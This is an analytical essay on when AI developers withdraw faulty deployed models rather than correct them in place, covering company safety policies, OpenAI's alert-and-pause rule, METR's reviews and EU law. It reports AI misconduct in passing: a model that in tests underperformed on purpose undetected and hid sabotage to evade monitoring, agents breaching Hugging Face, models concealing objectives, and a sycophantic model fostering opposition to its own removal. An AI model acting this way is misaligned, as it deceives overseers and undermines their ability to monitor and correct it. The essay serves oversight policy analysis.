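Since a correction may not last, a developer should ideally decide in advance what would make it withdraw a model. Several companies have published safety policies that deal with this, and European law imposes some duties. Most of the published conditions apply before a model's release. Conditions that would oblige a company to withdraw a product people already use are much harder to find.

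### The deployment corrections framework

In September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues published their framework, which sorts a developer's possible responses into five kinds: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, limiting its abilities or features, banning certain uses, and shutting it down. Microsoft's cap on Bing conversations fits the third kind, limiting abilities or features, which includes resetting a session after a set number of prompts.

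A developer can combine these responses. In one hypothetical scenario, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, and political operatives then use the model to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for almost everyone but exempts pre-approved customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit months later, after finding the culprits and adding other safeguards.

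A second scenario ends in a shutdown. Attackers use a leaked rival model to write prompts that get past a company's filters, and the company's model has already given out a process for making airborne rabies. Correction in place fails because the attackers find new ways through faster than the company can block them. The company considers keeping the model available to trusted customers, but decides that this wouldn't contain the harm because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It therefore cuts off everyone, and restores the service only after retraining its detection systems against the leaked model.

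O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish several kinds of shutdown. A company can remove earlier versions along with the current one if it is unclear whether reverting to one would solve the problem. OpenAI might have considered this in April 2025, since the version of GPT-4o it restored was reportedly still sycophantic. A company can also promise not to bring a model back until an independent reviewer approves, whereas Peter Lee's condition for Tay's return left that judgement to Microsoft.

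Before an incident, the developer should work out what could go wrong, decide what will trigger a restriction and who can order it, arrange fallbacks for customers, and make sure its contracts allow it to restrict the model. Some triggers should be automatic, because a fast failure may leave no time for a meeting, but others need human judgement.

The framework gives several reasons developers might still hesitate. A shutdown can damage a company's reputation, cost it revenue and expose it to legal claims. Customers whose products stop working may move to a competitor, and in some industries an interruption could cause deaths. A cautious company may also fall behind a less cautious one, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be necessary.

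In a footnote, they observed that Tay and Galactica had gone offline too soon for many other products to depend on them. They worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more products relied on them. This was a good prediction, and it is more convincing than an explanation fitted to the later cases because they made it before most of those cases happened.

### Conditions in company policies

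Anthropic made the clearest promise to withdraw a released model. The 2024 and 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy covered models already in use that turned out to need stronger safeguards than they had. If interim measures could not reduce the risk adequately, Anthropic would "de-deploy" the model and replace it with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, and now relies more on periodic risk reports that set out its overall judgement.

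OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. Under its 2025 version, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. OpenAI can still release a model that reaches either level. After its August pause, for example, it released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, although the model had reached the Critical level for hacking.

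OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the launch, describes these protections but gives no condition for withdrawing the model. It also reports that, in tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI noted that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It promised to keep investigating but did not say how much worse the evasion would have to become before it withdrew the model.

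OpenAI may be changing its rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI thought its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. In September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this standard "aspirational", and it applies to training, not to products on sale.

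Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less definite. Under the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind "may" put deployment or further development on hold if a model approaches a dangerous level of capability and the available mitigations seem insufficient. A hold on deployment more naturally means delaying a launch, though it could also mean withdrawing a model already in use.

Anthropic's newest commitments also concern unreleased models. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying a frontier model by six weeks because its classifiers for blocking misuse were not yet good enough. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic also limited its employees' use of a model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with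 our safety and security progress by January", which leaves the judgment to Anthropic.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set a much more general condition for stopping altogether. He called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, but added in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". I think this is probably sincere, but it is of little use for deciding whether to withdraw a particular model, because a company can believe that safe AI is possible while selling an unsafe model.

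### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a more precise rule after the Hugging Face incident. When its monitors detect a model doing something dangerous, they page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects these people to pause whatever the model is doing unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The new rule reverses the usual burden of proof by making uncertainty a reason to stop. In June 2026, staff on call had decided they didn't need to stop a test in which agents were misbehaving. Under the new rule, an engineer who can't tell whether an agent is attacking a server or running an authorised exercise has to pause it before investigating.

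The 30 minutes begin when staff receive the alert. Fortune (2026) reported that the monitors are designed to send the alert within 30 minutes of the activity, so an agent could have about an hour before anyone had to stop it. A response within that hour would still have been much faster than OpenAI's in July. The company estimates that its current monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

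This estimate is a little generous, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitors. The rule also depends on getting an alert, and Astra's ability to evade monitors suggests that a future model might not trigger one. Constantin reported that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs, a substantial expense for OpenAI.

Fortune described the rule as applying to training runs and evaluations. OpenAI's own phrase, "the relevant activity", is broader, but its account doesn't suggest that staff would have to switch off ChatGPT after half an hour of doubt. Pausing ChatGPT would interrupt hundreds of millions of people, far more than the few researchers delayed by pausing an experiment. OpenAI is also working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, without waiting for a human decision. This would make a false alarm harder to catch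 in time, so the company will probably be even more reluctant to apply autonomous shutdown to its products.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in August 2026, covering February to July. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

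In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic based this rating on the claims that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations would very likely have been noticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder misalignment. It also listed ways it could be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than it believed, or have faults that appeared only in situations it had not examined.

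METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

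The reason for a low risk rating matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, a 1% chance that it is capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. If these chances are independent, the risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises fiftyfold, to 2.5%. A low rating that depends on limited capabilities can therefore justify keeping today's model available, but it is little evidence of whether the developer could correct a stronger one.

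Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made minor edits in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

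METR had less freedom to publish in November, when it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders to rely on METR's judgement. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. Even a numbered threshold would not help much if the company and its reviewers can't agree on whether a model has reached it.

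### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The definitions of withdrawal and recall in Article 3 matter mostly because of Article 20. Under that article, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk AI system breaks the Act must immediately withdraw or recall the system, or take the milder step of correcting or disabling it, "as appropriate". The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and notify the authorities.

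Article 20 does not rank these remedies. A company that can quickly bring a system into line with the Act may leave it running, so correction in place is a proper response to a fault under European law. But the correction must make the system comply, and a filter that blocks only the examples in the news might not.

The duty applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people for credit. A general chatbot such as Bing chat would not normally count. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed it to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

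Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply with these rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, if a model's systemic risks are unacceptable, a signatory must take steps that can include withdrawing or recalling it "as necessary". Systemic risks are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. This comes closer to setting a condition for withdrawing a released model than most company policies do. But each signatory sets its own criteria for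 acceptable risk, and a rude or sycophantic chatbot would probably not count as an unacceptable systemic risk.

*Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) reported Anthropic's proposal on 10 June. Two days later, the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's own best models offline, evidently without needing a law written for the purpose. By August, lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

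### How much the promises can show

A company writes its own safety policy, usually judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and can change those conditions. It also benefits from looking careful to customers and regulators. A promise to withdraw a dangerous model is therefore weak evidence that the company would do so, especially if the model earns a lot of money.

A company's statements are more credible when they go against its own interest. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company disclosed in it that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Neither company had an obvious commercial reason to disclose these problems, although a reputation for candour also has some value.

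What companies do is a better test of their promises. OpenAI promised in 2025 to block launches over faults in behaviour, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Its 2026 pauses and Anthropic's November delay also suggest that these companies will accept some loss before release. They have done hardly anything that would test their promises about products already on sale. None of the companies that withdrew a chatbot or model, from Tay to GPT-4o, appears to have done so because a published safety policy required it.

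## Theory: what keeping a faulty model online reveals about confidence

Anyone can see that a company has kept a faulty product on sale, but the company's confidence in its correction is harder to observe. The argument for inferring one from the other has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Withdrawal of faulty AI systems has become rarer.
2. Developers withdraw a system when they doubt that they can correct it.
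3. So developers now doubt their corrections less than they used to.

The incident records can't settle the first premise, that withdrawal has become rarer, because the mix of products changed along with the responses. Some owners still withdraw chatbots. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures in language-model applications, finds that about 20% of incidents that damaged a reputation had severe consequences for the organisation running the system, which often took it offline. The examples include chatbots run by the parcel company DPD and a Chevrolet dealership, both after ChatGPT's launch. The share is probably lower among all failures, since *RealHarm* covers only publicly reported ones. Even if the first premise is true, the conclusion still depends on the second.

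### Doubt and withdrawal

The second premise can be read in two ways. If it means that developers withdraw a system whenever they doubt a correction, then a developer that keeps its system online has no such doubt, and the conclusion follows. If it means that they withdraw a system only when they doubt a correction, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a developer might have doubts and keep the system online anyway. The argument is valid only on the first reading, which is much less plausible.

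Anthropic gave a counterexample in June 2026, when US export controls forced it to suspend Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow jailbreak, but wrote that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic therefore wanted to keep selling a model whose safeguards it expected to fail at some point. It thought the harm so far was small because the reported technique had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

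Car recalls offer a more systematic test. Xie (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing*, found that manufacturers delay large safety recalls when they have long-term debt to refinance. The debts' due dates were already set, and Xie found that differences in what the manufacturers knew about the defects did not explain the delays. Mao, Dong and Lee (2022), in *Before It’s Too Late*, modelled a manufacturer that maximises profit and found support for the model in car-industry data. Such a manufacturer is more likely to consider delaying a recall when the product earns a lot relative to the recall's cost, and when publicity about the recall would hurt sales more.

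Mao and colleagues also found that a company willing to delay a recall puts less effort into investigating the defect. Confidence may therefore not be a sign of skill, because a company can stay confident by not looking very hard. Unlike a company withdrawing a chatbot, a carmaker has to repair each car separately, but both decisions can depend on money as well as on beliefs about the fault.

### A decision model

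Suppose a company discovers a fault in its product and must choose between withdrawing the product and correcting it in place. If the product stays online, the fault costs the company h per day for the t days the correction takes. The correction holds with probability p. If it fails, lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity cost the company a further R. Withdrawal costs w per day for T days and, in this model, ends the harm immediately.

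Staying online is cheaper when

ht + (1 − p)R < wT

Rearranging this gives p*, the least confidence that the company needs:

p* = 1 − (wT − ht)/R

The table uses invented figures, with all costs in millions of dollars.

| Product | w | T | h | t | R | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research demo | 0.01 | 30 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Large product | 20 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 1,000 | About 0.40 |
| Larger product | 50 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 1,000 | Below 0 |

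Withdrawing the demo for 30 days costs $300,000, as much as leaving the fault in place for three days, so a developer that is certain its correction will hold saves nothing by staying online. Withdrawing the large product costs $600 million, so its owner stays online even if it thinks the correction is slightly more likely to fail than to hold. In the last row, withdrawal costs $1.5 billion and staying costs at most $1.003 billion, so the company stays online even if it is sure the correction will fail.

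A developer that is 70% confident in both cases would therefore close the demo and keep the large product online. If the same developer ran demos in 2016 and large products in 2026, an outsider might think it had become more confident.

The invented losses are plausible. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a figure of roughly $17 billion for the third quarter alone, about $185 million a day. These figures cover the whole company, and customers who lose one Claude model can often use another, so suspending a single model would cost much less. But Anthropic has committed to buying enormous amounts of computing power, and it would have to pay for much of this whether or not customers used it. Suspension may also hurt the company's reputation.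 Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that government actions like the one in June could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*).

R is much harder to estimate. *RealHarm* links a fall of about $100 billion in the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to a factual error in a promotional video for Google's chatbot Bard. If a failed correction cost that much, p* for the large product would rise to 0.994. But a share price can recover, and the error may have caused only part of the loss. Popchanovska and colleagues note that a fall of this size in Alphabet's value coincided with wider criticism of its readiness in AI.

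### Why the choice doesn't reveal the belief

Outsiders don't know R, so they can't infer p from the decision. Suppose one company is 90% confident in a correction and expects a failure to cost $5 billion, while another is 50% confident and expects a failure to cost $1 billion. Each has an expected loss of $500 million from failure. If their other figures matched the large product's, both would keep their models online, and outsiders couldn't tell from that choice which company was more confident in its correction.

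Economists call a more general version of this the identification problem. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) explains that even a complete record of a person's choices between bets fits more than one set of beliefs. An observer can identify the right one only by assuming that a payoff is worth the same to the person whatever happens. That may not hold here, because a company might value an extra million dollars more after a failed correction has led to a lawsuit. According to *Belief identification by proxy* (2023), Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, conceded that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

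It would help if a developer published its estimate of p before anyone knew the result, along with a definition of failure. The definition would need care, because "the correction holds" is ambiguous. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a self-driving system that was in a fatal crash with a parked firetruck in 2023. They infer from the lack of later reports that its maker corrected that fault. In 2025 the same system was in a crash involving a parked school bus. The correction for firetrucks had probably held, but it had not covered other public service vehicles stopped in traffic.

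Chang and colleagues compare correcting single errors with correcting whole groups of related ones. In their model, there are M situations that the system can't handle, divided equally into K groups. In each round, users run into one situation at random and the developer tries to correct any error. If each attempt to correct a single error succeeds with probability q, the expected number of rounds needed to correct them all is

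(M/q) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

With 100 situations and a 90% success rate, the expected number of rounds is about 576. If the developer corrects whole groups instead, the number of groups, K, replaces the number of situations, M. With ten groups and a success rate of only 45%, the expected number falls to about 65. A developer can therefore be 90% confident in every correction and still expect users to find new faults for years. The model assumes that corrections never undo each other, which is optimistic for AI systems.

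### What the decision model leaves out

The model includes only the company's own costs. Suppose a failed correction of the large product would also cost other people $4 billion. Including their losses raises the minimum confidence needed to stay online from 0.40 to 0.88. A company that is 60% confident would therefore keep the product online even though withdrawing it would be better for everyone affected, taken together. Including what users lose when a useful product is withdrawn would lower the minimum again.

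For the worst faults, the gap could be much larger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes the prospectus’s warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. No company can pay out more than it has, so beyond that point a worse disaster does not increase R. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers dangers to shareholders at length and says little about dangers to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to focus on shareholders, but a company that did the same in its safety decisions would withdraw its products too rarely.

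The model also leaves out rollbacks. Suppose going back to an older version of the large product would end the fault but cost $2 million a day for 30 days, because customers like the older version a little less. Correcting the new version in place is better only if p is above 0.943, so a company that is 90% sure of its correction would still roll back. OpenAI could therefore have rolled back GPT-4o while still being quite confident in the corrections it was testing. For the same reason, a company that keeps a faulty version when it could return to a good older one reveals more confidence than a company without that option.

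Withdrawal may not end the harm either. *AI Debris* (2026) is about the risks that remain after an organisation shuts down a failed system, and recommends a formal procedure that preserves a record of the system's decisions and makes someone responsible for them. If some of the harm continues after withdrawal, withdrawal is worth less and p* falls. p* also falls if the company can try a correction for a few days and withdraw the product if the correction fails, because this limits R.

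### Rival explanations

Better tools are hard to separate from confidence because they give developers good reason to be confident. But a tool may help a company stop a fault quickly without making the correction more likely to last. Recurrence rates over several years would show whether developers have become better at lasting repairs or only faster at stopping faults. Better repairs should make faults return less often, whereas faster responses should only shorten the time each fault lasts when it returns.

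Another possibility is that users now depend on the products, which makes sudden withdrawal harder even for a company that expects to retire the model eventually. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, reports that Amazon, OpenAI and Google document how they retire models, including advance notice to customers. An overnight withdrawal would badly disrupt business customers who plan around these notices. In the campaign by ChatGPT users to save GPT-4o, Wu found that about 30% of roughly 57,000 relevant posts concerned people's experiences with the model or their trust in OpenAI.

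With GPT-4o, the fault may even have helped to create the dependence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. A model's flattery could therefore make it harder to withdraw. To test whether dependence matters more than confidence, researchers could compare how often companies withdraw products over equally repairable faults found a week and a year after launch. Confidence in the repair should be about the same in both cases, so if companies withdraw the newer products more often, dependence is the likelier reason.

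Revenue often grows with dependence, but people can depend on a product that earns little. Lai discusses research on the companion app Soulmate, which closed even though its users were so attached to it that they described the shutdown as a death. To isolate the effect of money, researchers could copy Xie's approach and look for financial deadlines that a company had fixed before anyone discovered a fault. If companies become less willing to withdraw products just before such deadlines, their confidence is unlikely to be the reason. Anthropic's share sale is an obvious case to study. About five weeks after its prospectus became public, the company announced a six-week delay to a new model, which is some evidence against a purely financial explanation, even if postponing a launch is easier than withdrawing a product people already pay for.

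Competition also gives companies a reason to keep a faulty model online, since customers who leave during a withdrawal may not come back. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled two competing software companies and found that the one with the more valuable product launches earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, and spends more on correcting them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will slow its development only if the whole industry does. A good test would be a rule that made every developer suspend models with a certain fault. A company that supported the rule but refused to suspend its own model alone would be more worried about its rivals than confident in its correction.

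The public may also have become more tolerant. People who have used chatbots for years expect some nonsense, so each error harms the company less. A company that acts on its confidence in correcting faults would withdraw a product with a fault that few people notice but nobody knows how to correct, while one that acts on public opinion would withdraw a product with a fault that causes outrage but is easy to correct. Companies have long tolerated invented facts, a fault that is familiar to the public and difficult to correct, which suggests that public opinion matters a great deal.

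Finally, developers may be stopping their worst models before release, which would make withdrawals rarer because the faults that reach the public would be milder. Anthropic said that it and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. *I Don’t “Recall”* models how companies choose between taking the time to rule out defects through testing and launching early at the risk of a recall. To tell screening from confidence, researchers should compare how companies have responded over time to public faults of equal severity. If companies are as likely as before to withdraw a product over a serious fault, screening could explain the decline.

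Screening and confidence also lead to different expectations about what happens before launch. A developer that is confident it can correct any problem later has less reason to test carefully or delay a release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic postponed its newest model, so neither seems to be that confident.

These explanations can all be true at once. Revenue and dependence look especially important in the decision model because they can raise w a thousandfold between a demo and a large product, while p can never exceed 1. But this result partly reflects the invented figures, and it has little bearing on a fault that could cause a disaster, where R might be larger than any loss from withdrawal.

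### Cheap correction as a reason to stay

Defenders of the confidence reading can reply that quick, easy correction is a reason to keep a model online. On this view, a company only needs to believe that it can correct the fault whenever it comes back, even if the first correction doesn't last.

The decision model supports this reply when a fault does a lot of damage each day. Suppose the fault in the large product costs $100 million a day instead of $1 million. A company that needs 30 days to correct it would lose $3 billion by staying online and $600 million by withdrawing, so it should withdraw however confident it is. A company that needs three days should stay if p is above 0.70. If both companies are 80% confident, only the faster one stays, and its decision reveals a real technical advantage.

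The reply is stronger when the company can try more than once. In the earlier example, the fault costs $1 million a day. Suppose a failed correction has no consequence except the time needed for another try. If each attempt takes three days and has a 10% chance of success, the company will need ten attempts on average and lose about $30 million, far less than the $600 million that withdrawal would cost. The company can therefore be right to stay online even if it reasonably expects nearly every correction to fail.

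This works especially well for products with many users. The later published version of *Sell First, Fix Later* points out that a software company pays to develop a patch once and can then copy it to every customer at almost no cost. A larger market therefore gives the company more reason to release a faulty product early and fix it afterwards. Editing a system prompt is even cheaper than developing a patch.

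But hosting, by making correction easy, can also lead a company to leave more faults in place. *Patching the Cloud* compares software that a company runs for its customers with software that customers run themselves. The hosting company pays more of the costs of defects, yet in the model it makes more profit by releasing earlier, with more defects, and correcting a smaller share of them.

The reply successfully defends one kind of confidence, the belief that a developer can stop a given fault quickly. It doesn't show that developers expect their corrections to last or trust their models' underlying dispositions. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" because the models are getting better at concealing their objectives. Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of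 real alarm, but Anthropic kept selling the models despite the risk it had described.

The most useful evidence of the stronger kinds of confidence comes from cases where a company could have withdrawn a product while losing little, and chose not to. BlenderBot 3 is the closest case, but Meta would still have lost conversations it wanted for training if it had closed the demo.
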